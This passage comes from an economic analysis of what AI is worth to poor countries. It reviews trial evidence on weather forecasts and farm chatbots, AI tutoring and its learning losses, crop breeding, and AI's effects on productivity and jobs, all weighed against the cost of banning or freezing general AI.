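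Across all the groups, food consumption was 7% higher with the forecast, or 87 cents per person per month. That result is statistically significant by itself, but not after Burlig and colleagues correct for testing several outcomes. An index that combines food, other spending, assets, livestock and savings rose by 0.06 standard deviations.

One season's profits are a poor measure of a forecast's value. Aitken and colleagues show mathematically that a forecast can make a cautious farmer better off while lowering her average profit. For example, a farmer who hears that drought is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in normal weather. She gives up some income in most years to avoid losing nearly everything in a bad one. Aitken and colleagues therefore prefer to test whether farmers change their decisions. The Telangana farmers clearly changed theirs, but this test doesn't measure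 the forecast's value in dollars.

### Tracing the $560 figure

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports a much larger benefit. According to Telangana Today's (2026) account of the report, an AI forecasting system in Telangana led some farmers to spend up to a third more and gave others net savings of as much as $560. EPIC India links the figure to research in nearly 250 villages, which matches the trial by Burlig and colleagues.

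But the forecast in that trial came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, not from an AI weather model. The institute used a method published in 2016, which predicts the start of the monsoon from temperature and humidity in two regions. In the October 2025 draft of the study, net savings rose by an average of $184, which could easily be due to chance, and most of the rise was a fall in debt. The $560 may come from one group of farmers or an earlier draft, since "as much as" usually means the best of several results. EPIC India also wrongly reports that some farmers cut costs by a third after a favourable forecast, when they spent about a third more.

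Claims that text-message forecasts raise yields and incomes can be weaker still. UCAR, an American consortium for weather research, reports that surveys found up to 80% more income among maize farmers who subscribed to forecasts from Ignitia, a company working in West Africa. But subscribers paid three or four cents a message, and farmers who choose to pay for forecasts were probably already richer or keener than their neighbours. Innovations for Poverty Action (2018) describes a proper evaluation of Ignitia's forecasts in Ghana. According to the Innovation Commission, farmers in that study changed their timing, planting and spreading fertilizer on days when light rain was forecast. The commission does not list the study among the trials that measured a financial gain.

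A more believable claim comes from Kenya, where a two-year pilot of text-message forecasts raised yields by 12% compared with a control group, according to *Tomorrow.io, TomorrowNow.org, and One Acre Fund Boost Kenyan Farmers’ Yields by 12%* (2025). But the source is a press release from the company that supplied the forecasts.

### The value of a forecast per farmer

The Innovation Commission found six randomised trials of weather forecasts, and farmers changed their behaviour in five of them. In Pakistan, they used less pesticide and irrigation when forecasts predicted heavy rain. In Benin, they spent less on labour and harvested more. The exception was a trial in the Indian state of Maharashtra, where farmers received up to a hundred messages a month about weather, prices and crops, and may have stopped reading them.

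In four trials, the estimated gain ranged from $5 to $141 per farmer. The range is wide partly because some estimates are very uncertain, including a $103 saving in labour costs in Colombia. A voice service in Odisha that added farming advice to the forecast raised profits by $4.50 to $13 on average, and by $30 to $47 in places with too much rain. The commission has an interest in good results, because its staff work in the University of Chicago lab that helped India with the 2025 forecasts.

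A cautious estimate would therefore start at $5 per farmer per year. Trials like these usually average the gain over everyone offered the forecast, so multiplying by the share of farmers who acted on it would adjust for inaction twice. But many messages in a mass programme go unread or unexplained, and the table halves the gain as an assumed allowance for this.

| Case | Farmers | Gain per farmer | Share of the gain achieved | Total a year |
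|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's 2025 programme | 38 million | $5 | 50% | $95 million |
| Every farmer on India's national phone list | 100 million | $5 | 50% | $250 million |
| The same, with the best average from Odisha | 100 million | $13 | 50% | $650 million |
| 200 million farms in several countries | 200 million | $5 | 50% | $500 million |
| India's 2025 programme, with the $560 figure | 38 million | $560 | 100% | $21 billion |

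The Indian programme cost about $1 million in total, or 2.7 cents per farmer, so even the gain in the first case would be more than 90 times the cost. The last case shows that a headline figure can badly distort an estimate. At a large scale, some of the gain would pass from farmers to food buyers, because bigger harvests lower prices.

Almost none of this gain depends on general AI, and physics models could provide some of it without any AI. A language model might add to it by explaining a forecast in a farmer's language and for her crops, but no trial has yet measured how much that would be worth.

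### Existing general models: farm chatbots

Farmer.Chat, an assistant from the non-profit Digital Green, answers farmers' questions by text or voice and can examine photos of sick plants. Digital Green had tried chatbots before, but according to the Rockefeller Foundation, only generative AI let it turn a large library of farming material into answers in local languages. By early 2026 the app supported 15 languages, and Digital Green India was working with OpenAI (Sharma (2026), in *FarmerChat App By Digital Green India Lets Farmers Assess And Improve Their Produce*).

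60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed by phone 450 Kenyan farmers who had used the Farmer.Chat app that year. Nearly all thought their farming had improved, and 78% reported a much better season. But the survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the app's effect from that of good rain. Users' enthusiasm is also weak evidence of benefit, as the Kano health workers' praise for the language model showed.

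In one useful check, 60 Decibels asked farmers what they had done after their last question and compared their answers with the app's advice. About two-thirds had taken some action, and 49% of the actions matched the advice at least partly, so roughly a third of users had done something close to what the app recommended. The check did not test whether the advice was right. One farmer who sent a photo of a diseased avocado got no advice because the app did not cover avocados.

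The users were also better educated than typical smallholders. Half had been to a university or polytechnic, and only 1% had no schooling. Farmers with less education might gain more from an adviser on their phone, but they are less likely to own a smartphone or pay for data.

A much better test is under way in Nakuru County, Kenya. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate 2025) describes a randomised trial of Farmer.Chat with 3,000 households in 600 villages. The trial will measure farming practices, yields and income over two seasons and is due to end in March 2027. Until its results are available, any figure for a farm chatbot's effect on income is a guess.

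### Text messages and videos without general AI

The chatbot's benefit should be compared with that of simpler services, which a ban on general AI would still allow. In 2019, the economists Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach reviewed trials of farming advice by mobile phone in sub-Saharan Africa and India. On average, the advice raised yields by 4% and the odds that farmers would use a recommended input, such as lime for acid soil, by 22%. The effect is small, but the advice is cheap to deliver. The Odisha voice service costs less than 20 cents per farmer a year now that it reaches five million people.

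Results vary a good deal between services. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* counts more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries and notes that some early services, including text messages in India and videos in Burkina Faso, had little effect. J-PAL's *Video-based support for small-scale farmers around the world* reports that Digital Green's videos, in which local farmers demonstrate a method, did well in a trial in Bihar and have since reached over 7.2 million farmers.

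A chatbot could do better than these services because it can answer a farmer's own question. A text message about maize doesn't help a woman whose goats are sick. Suppose a family grows maize worth $400 a year, and text messages would raise the yield by 4% while a chatbot would raise it by 7%. The chatbot would be worth $28 a year, but losing it would cost the family only $12 if they could get the text messages instead. The 7% is invented, and the Nakuru trial should help to replace it.

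### Narrow AI: crop breeding

Plant breeders cross promising plants, grow the offspring and keep the best. Identifying the best is slow because breeders have to test the offspring in several places and seasons. Genomic selection shortens this step. Breeders record the DNA and yields of a few hundred or a few thousand plants and fit a model that predicts yield from DNA. They can then test the DNA of new seedlings and cross the most promising ones without waiting for a harvest.

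A standard formula in breeding gives the improvement per year:

yearly gain = *i* × *a* × *σ* / *L*

Here *i* is how strictly breeders select, *a* is how accurately they identify the best plants, *σ* is how much the plants differ genetically, and *L* is the length of a breeding cycle in years. Suppose *i* is 1.5 and *σ* is 5% of yield. If field tests have an accuracy of 0.8 and take five years per cycle, yields improve by 1.2% a year. DNA predictions are less accurate, at perhaps 0.5, but they can cut the cycle to two years, which raises the improvement to about 1.9% a year. Breeders would then make ten years of conventional progress in a little over six.

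Yoseph Beyene and colleagues at the maize research centre CIMMYT used genomic selection to breed African maize hybrids that yielded about 7% more under drought than conventionally bred ones. In Nigeria, farmers can now grow cassava varieties from a breeding project that adopted genomic selection in 2012.

The models involved are narrow, whether they use deep learning or, as most do, ordinary statistics. Osval Montesinos-López and colleagues reviewed deep learning for these predictions in 2021 and found no clear advantage in accuracy over older methods.

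General AI might still speed up breeding by planning crosses, proposing gene edits or working out why a variety failed, though this is a projection. As with medicines, the gain depends on how much delay is avoided. If a new maize variety added $40 a hectare each year on five million hectares, each year of delay would cost farmers and their customers $200 million. But faster breeding helps only if farmers get the seed. Around 2010, the improved varieties in African fields were about 14 years old on average, according to research by Tom Walker and Jeffrey Alwang. Slow distribution could cancel out the time saved in breeding, much as it would have for an earlier hepatitis B vaccine.

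## Estimating gains in schooling

The World Bank estimated in 2022, after the pandemic's long school closures, that about 70% of ten-year-olds in poor countries could not read and understand a simple text. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) still uses this figure. Most of these children go to school, but they can't follow the lessons and fall further behind as the curriculum moves on.

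### Teaching at the pupil's level

J-PAL's *AI for social good* describes a third-grade teacher who may face fifty pupils with different languages and levels of learning. If she follows the textbook, she loses the children who can't read it yet, but going back to the alphabet wastes the others' time. A private tutor would start from what each child knows, but no poor country can afford one for every child. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with their own tutors outscored those in ordinary classes by two standard deviations. Later trials found much smaller effects, typically around a third of a standard deviation, which is still large for education.

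Adaptive software imitates one part of a tutor's work by using a pupil's mistakes to choose the next exercise from thousands sorted by difficulty. A girl who fails at fractions because she can't divide, for example, gets practice in division. Such software is narrow AI or something simpler. A general language model needs no stock of exercises and can hold a conversation. According to Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, it can also answer a pupil's follow-up questions and give detailed feedback on open-ended answers. However, it will also write the pupil's homework, which adaptive software does not do.

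### Narrow software: Mindspark and Rori

The strongest evidence for adaptive software in a poor country comes from Mindspark, an Indian program. In a 2015 trial in Delhi, middle-school pupils won places by lottery at after-school centres, where they split each session between the software and a small group with an assistant. Central Square Foundation reports that after four and a half months, the winners were 0.37 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.23 in Hindi. The weakest pupils benefited most in relative terms, because they were making no progress at school.

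In *Adapting for scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2025) then tested a version of Mindspark that fits into government school timetables. The sample was 80 schools in Rajasthan, according to J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*. After 18 months, pupils with the software were ahead by 0.22 standard deviations in maths and 0.20 in Hindi. These are good results, but the monthly gain in maths was only about a seventh of that in Delhi. Pupils learned in proportion to the time they spent on the software, and they used it less when schools had fewer staff to run the sessions. By 2024–25, Mindspark was in more than 2,200 government schools.

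A trial in Ghana tested Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. Pupils with Rori used it on a phone for an hour a week over eight months and finished 0.36 standard deviations ahead of those without it. Rori relied heavily on short lessons that people had written in advance, so its success is weak evidence that a maths tutor needs a general model.

### General models: Nigeria and Sierra Leone

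The best-known trial of a general model ran in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. De Simone and colleagues, who work with the World Bank, invited first-year senior secondary pupils at nine public schools with computer labs. About half signed up, and a lottery assigned 657 of them to twelve 90-minute after-school sessions. These pupils worked in pairs on English topics with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt that set the model up as a tutor, then walked around the room to keep pupils on task. Attendance averaged 72%, despite power cuts and internet failures.

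The lottery winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the pupils who lost. The more widely quoted figure of 0.31 is for the whole test, which also had questions about AI and digital skills. On the schools' own English exam, the gain was 0.21. This last result is the most convincing of the three because the exam was not written for the trial and covered much more than the twelve sessions did.

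The trial has two serious weaknesses. Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test, so the two groups who took it may have differed from the start. The effect stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues corrected for this, but it fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when they left out the largest school. The losers also got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of up to 18 extra hours of English with a teacher. De Simone and colleagues reasonably argue that extra teaching in large groups usually achieves little, but a third group with a teacher and no chatbot would have shown whether that was true here.

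They equate the gain in English with a year and a half of ordinary schooling. This is less extraordinary than it sounds, because it implies that pupils in Nigerian schools normally improve by only about 0.16 standard deviations a year.

A newer trial in Sierra Leone avoided the problem of extra lessons. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. For eight weeks in late 2025, half of the classes, chosen at random, used the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons. The other classes had ordinary maths lessons from teachers who had received the same training. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. Google has an interest in the result, but it registered its analysis plan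 before the trial began.

In both trials, stronger pupils gained more. The estimates from Sierra Leone imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, but only 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. This is a poor sign for the children counted in the 70% figure. Neither trial included primary pupils, and a ten-year-old who can't read a simple text couldn't use a chatbot's written explanations. A model that works by voice might help, but it would have to understand young children in a noisy classroom, in Krio or Edo as well as English.

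### When the chatbot does the work

A general model can also reduce learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey practised maths problems and then took a test without help. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed as a tutor, and the rest with no AI.

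Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the group without AI on the practice problems but 17% worse on the test. The World Bank's review of tutoring trials puts the loss on the test at 0.09 standard deviations. Many of the pupils had asked for the answers and so missed the practice.

The tutor ran on the same model with different instructions. It gave hints that teachers had helped to design and did not reveal the solution. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that its users did 127% better in practice but only matched the pupils who had worked without AI on the test. The better design removed nearly all of the harm but did not raise test scores. The Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials had similar safeguards and a teacher in the room. In Sierra Leone, Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages.

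Few pupils use AI under such supervision at home. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county where GDP per head is just under $6,000. Six months after pupils started using AI tools of their own choice, their homework scores had risen 18% and their exam scores had fallen 20%, relative to pupils who never used AI. About four-fifths of the users finished their homework so quickly and so well that they had probably copied the answers. Exam scores fell only slightly among users who spent a normal amount of time on homework.

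This study was not an experiment, and some pupils may have turned to AI just as they were losing interest in school. The estimated loss is also suspiciously large, at 1.4 standard deviations of the average exam score, or roughly 0.7 on the scale that most other studies use. But the pattern is plausible, and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found something similar among American undergraduates. Those with access to AI still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher a week later, but the benefit faded for students who had let AI write their essays.

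Such losses reduce *B*. Withdrawing general AI would prevent them, but freezing it would not, because the models pupils already have on their phones can do their homework.

### What better models could add

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested a general model against the kind of software that a ban would spare. The study followed 18 American schools for two years as they used Khanmigo, an AI tutor inside the practice website Khan Academy. Khan Academy with the tutor raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as it does without the tutor. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

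In a related experiment, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, required pupils to get three answers in a row right before moving on. This rule alone did not improve later test results. Adding AI help appeared to improve them, but the gain was only marginally significant.

Motivated learners get more from the same technology. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with expert human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. Among 2,383 participants, AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, and one AI tutor cost less than 1/900 as much as the human tutors.

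Existing models can therefore explain a topic well enough to teach it, and pupils who never ask a question would gain little from a model that explained it better, so the loss from a freeze looks modest. The loss would be much larger if a future model could keep a bored twelve-year-old working at fractions, which good teachers find hard and no trial has yet shown AI can do.

### Tools for teachers

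AI could also help children who never use a computer, by helping their teachers. The World Bank reports that school principals in Africa, Asia and Latin America spend 30–35% of their time on administration and budgets, and a language model could draft much of that paperwork. Teachers in Sierra Leone preferred an AI assistant on WhatsApp to searching the web, because its answers were more relevant and used less mobile data. Neither finding shows that pupils learn more, and the time principals save on paperwork would benefit pupils only if it went to teaching.

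The World Bank's best example is from Brazil, where software marked pupils' practice essays and gave feedback. Teachers then spent more time discussing arguments and structure with their pupils, whose scores on the national college entrance exam improved. The experiment took place in 2019 and used software built for this one task, so none of the proposed bans would cover it. There is much less evidence that general-purpose lesson planners raise pupils' scores.

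### Alternatives without AI, per dollar

Two of the most effective ways to improve poor schools need no AI. In structured pedagogy, teachers get detailed daily lesson plans, matching textbooks and regular visits from a coach. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* puts the typical gain at 0.6 to 0.9 years of ordinary schooling. The other, Teaching at the Right Level, comes from the Indian non-profit Pratham. For an hour or two a day, instructors group children by reading level rather than age, and move each child up when she is ready. In a trial in Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's learning camps raised test scores by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

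Human help can fail too. Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues (2023) found no benefit when tutors phoned pupils in Sierra Leone (*Live Tutoring Calls Did Not Improve Learning during the COVID-19 Pandemic*).

To compare cost-effectiveness, economists convert test-score gains into years of schooling at the standard of a top-performing country. The Nigerian pilot cost $48 per pupil. De Simone and colleagues estimate that each $100 bought 0.6 years of this schooling if the gains lasted one year and 1.9 if they lasted three. A review by the education economist Noam Angrist and colleagues found that the best programmes of any kind, including structured pedagogy and teaching by level, deliver about three per $100. On these figures, the chatbot was good value but less cost-effective than the best programmes.

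AI tutoring could become cheaper. De Simone and colleagues estimate that adding one more pupil to the Nigerian pilot would have cost only $9. At that price, AI tutoring would be better value than nearly everything else, if the effect held up. Mindspark, the adaptive software tested in Delhi, was about as good value as the pilot. At roughly $15 a month, it raised maths scores by 0.55 standard deviations per $100, compared with 0.50 in English in Benin City. Harvard Business School (2023) reports that Mindspark cost less than 70% of what the government spends on each child's schooling.

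### From test scores to earnings

Measured in later pay, the value of a gain in test scores at the time of the lessons is roughly:

lifetime gain = *d* × *k* × *w* × *E* × *A*

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, *k* is the share of that effect that lasts, *w* is the rise in pay per standard deviation of skill, and *E* is yearly earnings. *A* is the discounted number of working years. At a 3% discount rate, it is about 20 for a fifteen-year-old who will work from age 20 to 60.

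The table applies the formula to the English gain in Benin City. The first column of figures follows the lower of De Simone and colleagues' two estimates, and the second uses more cautious assumptions.

| | De Simone and colleagues | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Effect (*d*) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Share that lasts (*k*) | 100% | 50% |
| Rise in pay per standard deviation (*w*) | 59% | 20% |
| Yearly earnings (*E*) | $2,800 | $1,200 |
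| Extra pay per year | $392 | $29 |
| Lifetime gain per pupil | $7,767 | $576 |
| Gain per dollar of cost | $161 | $12 |

The 59% is implied by their estimated 14% rise in wages, which they based on Kenyan data because they had none for Nigeria. The figure comes from comparing people with different skills, who also differ in family background and health, so it probably overstates the effect of better English on pay. Surveys of adults in rich countries suggest about 18%.

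The earnings figure and the $48 cost also appear to be in different units. The earnings figure is Nigeria's GDP per head of $6,020, multiplied by the share of income that goes to labour. That $6,020 is in international dollars, which adjust for Nigeria's low prices, while the cost seems to be in ordinary dollars. At market exchange rates, GDP per head was about $1,600 in 2023, so this mismatch alone would inflate the return almost fourfold.

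Even $12 for every dollar is an excellent return, but a ban would lose less than the full $576 per pupil. If adaptive software could deliver 0.20 of the 0.24 standard deviations, withdrawing the chatbot would cost each pupil $96. Multiplying the gain per pupil by millions of pupils would also overstate the total if part of the reward for good English comes from being better at it than other job applicants. The effect of a more skilled workforce on the whole economy belongs in an estimate of growth.

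### From a pilot to a national programme

De Simone and colleagues found that each extra day of attendance was associated with a gain of about 0.03 standard deviations, with no sign of levelling off. From this they project that a full school year of sessions would add between 1.2 and 2.2 standard deviations. The study's twelve sessions are far too few to support that projection. Pupils may learn quickly from a new tool and then tire of it, or run out of topics that a chatbot teaches well.

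The World Bank's own review finds an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from 30 sessions of AI tutoring. Per session, that is about a fifth of the gain in English in Benin City. The average is rough because six of its 17 estimates come from an American programme that alternates human tutors with practice software. Small pilot studies may also exaggerate the typical effect, according to the review.

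Pilots tend to have advantages that a ministry can't reproduce everywhere. The pupils in Benin City were volunteers, and monitors checked every school. All nine schools had computer labs, whereas nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, according to a World Bank (2026) press release. Pupils also took the test straight after the last session, before they had time to forget.

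Programmes without AI also produce smaller gains when they expand. When Indian states asked their own teachers to run Pratham's method with little outside support, the gains sometimes disappeared because the teachers went back to the textbook. Across randomised trials of all kinds of schooling programmes in poor countries, the median effect is 0.10 standard deviations, and larger trials tend to find smaller effects. An estimate for a whole country should start near 0.10. With the other cautious assumptions unchanged, that effect would make AI tutoring worth about $240 per pupil. A trial of adaptive software across government schools in Andhra Pradesh should help show how much of a pilot's gain a state government can keep. The trial is due to end in March 2027, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India*.

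## Estimating gains in growth and jobs

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on growth for a whole economy. They ask how much more a country could produce with the same labour and capital, which they call a rise in total factor productivity (TFP). This estimate already includes the income gains from AI in farming and schooling.

### From tasks to productivity

The most common method comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. It treats the economy as a long list of tasks, from drafting contracts to picking tomatoes, and weights each by its share of GDP. If tasks that make up 5% of GDP become 20% cheaper, the country can produce about 1% more with the same resources. Over a decade, the rise in productivity is roughly:

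TFP gain = share of tasks affected × share adopted × cost saving

Acemoglu estimates that AI can affect about 20% of US tasks and that firms will find it worth using for 23% of those within ten years. He starts from a 27% saving in labour costs, but labour is about half the cost of a typical task, so the total saving is about 14%. The resulting gain is 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. The table compares his figures with two invented cases.

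| Case | Tasks affected | Share adopted | Cost saving | TFP gain in ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| More optimistic, rich country | 50% | 40% | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The same technology, poor country | 25% | 15% | 25% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

In the optimistic case each factor is roughly twice Acemoglu's, and the gain is almost eight times as large. Published estimates differ for much the same reason. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) work with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Their paper, *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, compares Acemoglu's 0.07% with three studies that put the gain at 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year. It attributes part of the difference to those studies' higher estimates of how much work AI can affect.

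Acemoglu's estimate of cost savings now looks too low. He averaged the results of two experiments, one with office workers using an early version of ChatGPT and one with customer-support agents using an older model. Both models were far weaker than those of late 2026. His 23% figure comes from a study of where computer vision would cost less than paying people. Fewer tasks would be cheaper to automate in a country with a tenth of American wages, although a chatbot is much cheaper to install than cameras and custom software.

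The formula also leaves out invention. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek reach some of the highest estimates by assuming that AI keeps speeding up research. Baumol's disease, an effect named after the economist William Baumol, slows growth across the whole economy. As AI makes software and analysis cheap, a growing share of spending goes to work that AI barely improves, such as building and nursing, where progress is slow.

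The low estimates are based on the kind of models a freeze would leave in use, so a freeze would remove little of the 0.66% gain Acemoglu estimates. It would mainly prevent the later improvements and inventions that the high estimates depend on. Most of these figures already account for adoption, so an estimator should multiply them by 1 − *r* but not by uptake.

### Estimates for poor countries

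The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its latest World Development Report, extends Acemoglu's approach to 52 countries. The expected gains in advanced economies are more than twice those in emerging and developing ones, where AI suits fewer jobs and fewer firms use it. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises the sustainable growth rate in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in emerging and developing economies, and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced ones.

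When the Bank released the report, it said AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century (World Bank press release, August 2026). The report's growth figures do not support that claim if it is about income. An extra 0.8 points of growth a year would make an economy about 8% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be, and ordinary growth of 4.1% would add that much in two years. The Bank may have been thinking more of services such as medical care. In June its chief economist, Indermit Gill, had warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

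The World Bank's forecasters published larger estimates that month in *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). They project that global TFP would grow by 0.8% a year without AI. One scenario adds 0.6 percentage points a year, the midpoint of existing estimates, and another adds one point. In a third, TFP growth reaches 2.7%, the fastest pace any economy in the historical data kept up for a decade. All three scenarios run from 2026 to 2039 and give every group of countries the same gain. The forecasters call these scenarios upper bounds and consider the equal gains especially optimistic for developing economies.

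In *The Global Impact of AI*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. They combine data on which jobs AI can affect with measures of each country's preparedness and access to the technology, as they explain in an article for RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Better preparedness and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

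The BIS researchers reach a similar result by simulation. They assume that AI raises American TFP by 0.5% a year for a decade, with smaller effects in countries that are less prepared for it or have fewer office jobs. GDP then rises over two percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. If other countries closed half their preparedness gap with the United States, the difference would fall below one point. The BIS counts South Korea and Singapore as emerging economies, so the difference for a country like Malawi is probably larger.

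Countries that hardly use AI could still gain from it through trade. Gambacorta and colleagues point out that a country that imports AI-intensive goods and services may pay less for them. The World Trade Organization expects AI to raise world trade by 34–37% by 2040, partly by reducing language barriers and speeding up customs. Even a country with no AI users would therefore lose some of these gains under a worldwide ban.

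### Why an exposed job is not a gain

The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could make another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in high-income ones. Low- and middle-income countries have roughly three billion workers, so these shares amount to about 135 million jobs at risk and nearly 490 million that could benefit.

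Both figures measure exposure, or how much of a job AI could do or help with. Researchers take a list of the tasks in each occupation, have experts or a language model score every task, and combine the scores. The results depend heavily on the definition of exposure. The Bank's two categories add up to about 21% of jobs in poor countries, but an IMF study with a broader definition put the exposed share at 40% in emerging and developing economies and 26% in low-income ones. The task lists also often come from the United States or Poland, where a secretary's work differs from that of a secretary in Dhaka who spends half the day with paper files.

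Suppose AI could halve the time a bookkeeper in Lusaka needs for the monthly accounts. She would count as exposed to AI in all of the following cases. If she has no computer, nothing changes. If she has one, her firm produces more only if it has other work for her. If it dismisses her instead, the owner gains at her expense.

The gain in output can be much smaller than the share of jobs that could benefit from AI. If AI made workers 15% more productive in all of the 16.2% of jobs that could benefit, and those jobs had average output, total output would rise by roughly 2.4%. If only a fifth of those workers used it, output would rise by roughly 0.5%. Few of them use it now. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) studied usage data from Anthropic and found that a small group of professionals accounts for virtually all the value of AI use in developing economies.

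Exposure could grow quickly if AI becomes able to do manual work. In the World Bank's moderate scenario, exposure reaches 25% of employment in poor countries by 2035. With breakthroughs in robotics, it passes 50%, because most people in these countries work with their hands. Many more jobs would then be at risk.

### Evidence from firms

Customer support offers some of the clearest evidence that AI can make workers in a poor country more productive. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied agents, many of them in the Philippines, who used an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

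But almost 90% of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and most of those businesses have no help desk. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a more relevant trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp that they could ask about anything from prices to suppliers, and the others got a standard business guide.

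Over five months, the adviser had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. However, owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their performance by about 15%, while those with weaker businesses did about 8% worse than similar owners without the adviser. The World Bank attributes much of the difference to how owners used the advice. Owners of weaker businesses were more likely to follow generic suggestions that did not suit their business. A shop with thin margins, for example, can lose money by following a tip to cut prices. Owners of stronger businesses asked for more specific advice and carried it out better.

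A suggestion helps a beginner in customer support because agents handle similar problems all day and can see at once whether a reply worked, while a shopkeeper faces open-ended decisions and may not learn for months that one was wrong. The health workers in Kano likewise could barely tell the language model's helpful recommendations from the others. A better model might help weaker owners by asking more questions before it advised them, so an estimate based on this trial could understate the gain from future AI. It could also overstate the gain, because some of the stronger owners' extra sales may have been taken from nearby competitors, which would add nothing to GDP.

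Evidence from larger firms is more favourable. Among 12,000 European firms, AI raised output per worker by 4% on average between 2019 and 2024. In China, the gains were larger in big and already productive firms. Managers in six developing countries told the World Bank they expect rapid progress in AI to raise their firms' output by 21% within three years with the same staff, and slow progress to raise it by 2%. These are forecasts from formal firms with at least five workers, so they should carry little weight in an estimate.

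### Explosive growth and who owns it

Some growth models predict effects far larger than any of these. In a standard model, a country that doubles its machines without doubling its workers gets less than twice the output, so the supply of workers limits growth. General AI that could do every job would remove the limit, because more computers and robots would mean more workers. In the simplest version, output is proportional to capital, and:

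growth rate = *s* × *A* − *d*

Here *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *A* is the yearly output of each unit of capital, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out in a year. If *s* is 50%, *A* is 0.4 and *d* is 5%, the economy grows by 15% a year. If AI also does research, *A* keeps rising and growth speeds up.

In a 2023 review of such models, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found it plausible but far from certain that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than today, or roughly 30% a year. They thought regulation, scarce materials or a few tasks that AI could not do might hold growth back. At 30% a year, world output would rise almost fourteenfold in a decade.

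Like Jones's model, these models usually assume that an average household owns the capital, which spreads the growth evenly. But most people in poor countries live on what they earn from work. If AI did all the work, income would go to the owners of chips, data centres, robots and land. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that labour-saving AI could leave developing countries worse off by destroying the value of their cheap labour.

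Even a small share of the gains from AI could matter to low-income countries, which have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank. If AI added $100 trillion a year to world output, close to the size of today's world economy, and people in those countries received 0.1% of it, they would gain $100 billion a year. That is roughly $170 for each of about 600 million people, in countries where average incomes are below about $1,100 a year. But a foreign company may own a data centre in Kigali, in which case most of the profit would leave Rwanda. People there would then depend on cheaper imports, taxes on foreign companies, or aid for their share of the gains.

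So far, AI has shifted income from workers to owners only modestly. In European regions, a doubling of AI innovation reduces workers' share of income by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 52%. Explosive growth would require AI that could replace people in nearly all work. Every proposed ban aims to stop AI at or before roughly that point, so even a ceiling ban would probably prevent explosive growth.

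### Call centres and other service exports

An estimate of these gains has to subtract the income that poor countries would lose to AI and that a ban might save. Call centres are the clearest case, because they gave many people in middle-income countries a first office job and a large language model can do much of the work.

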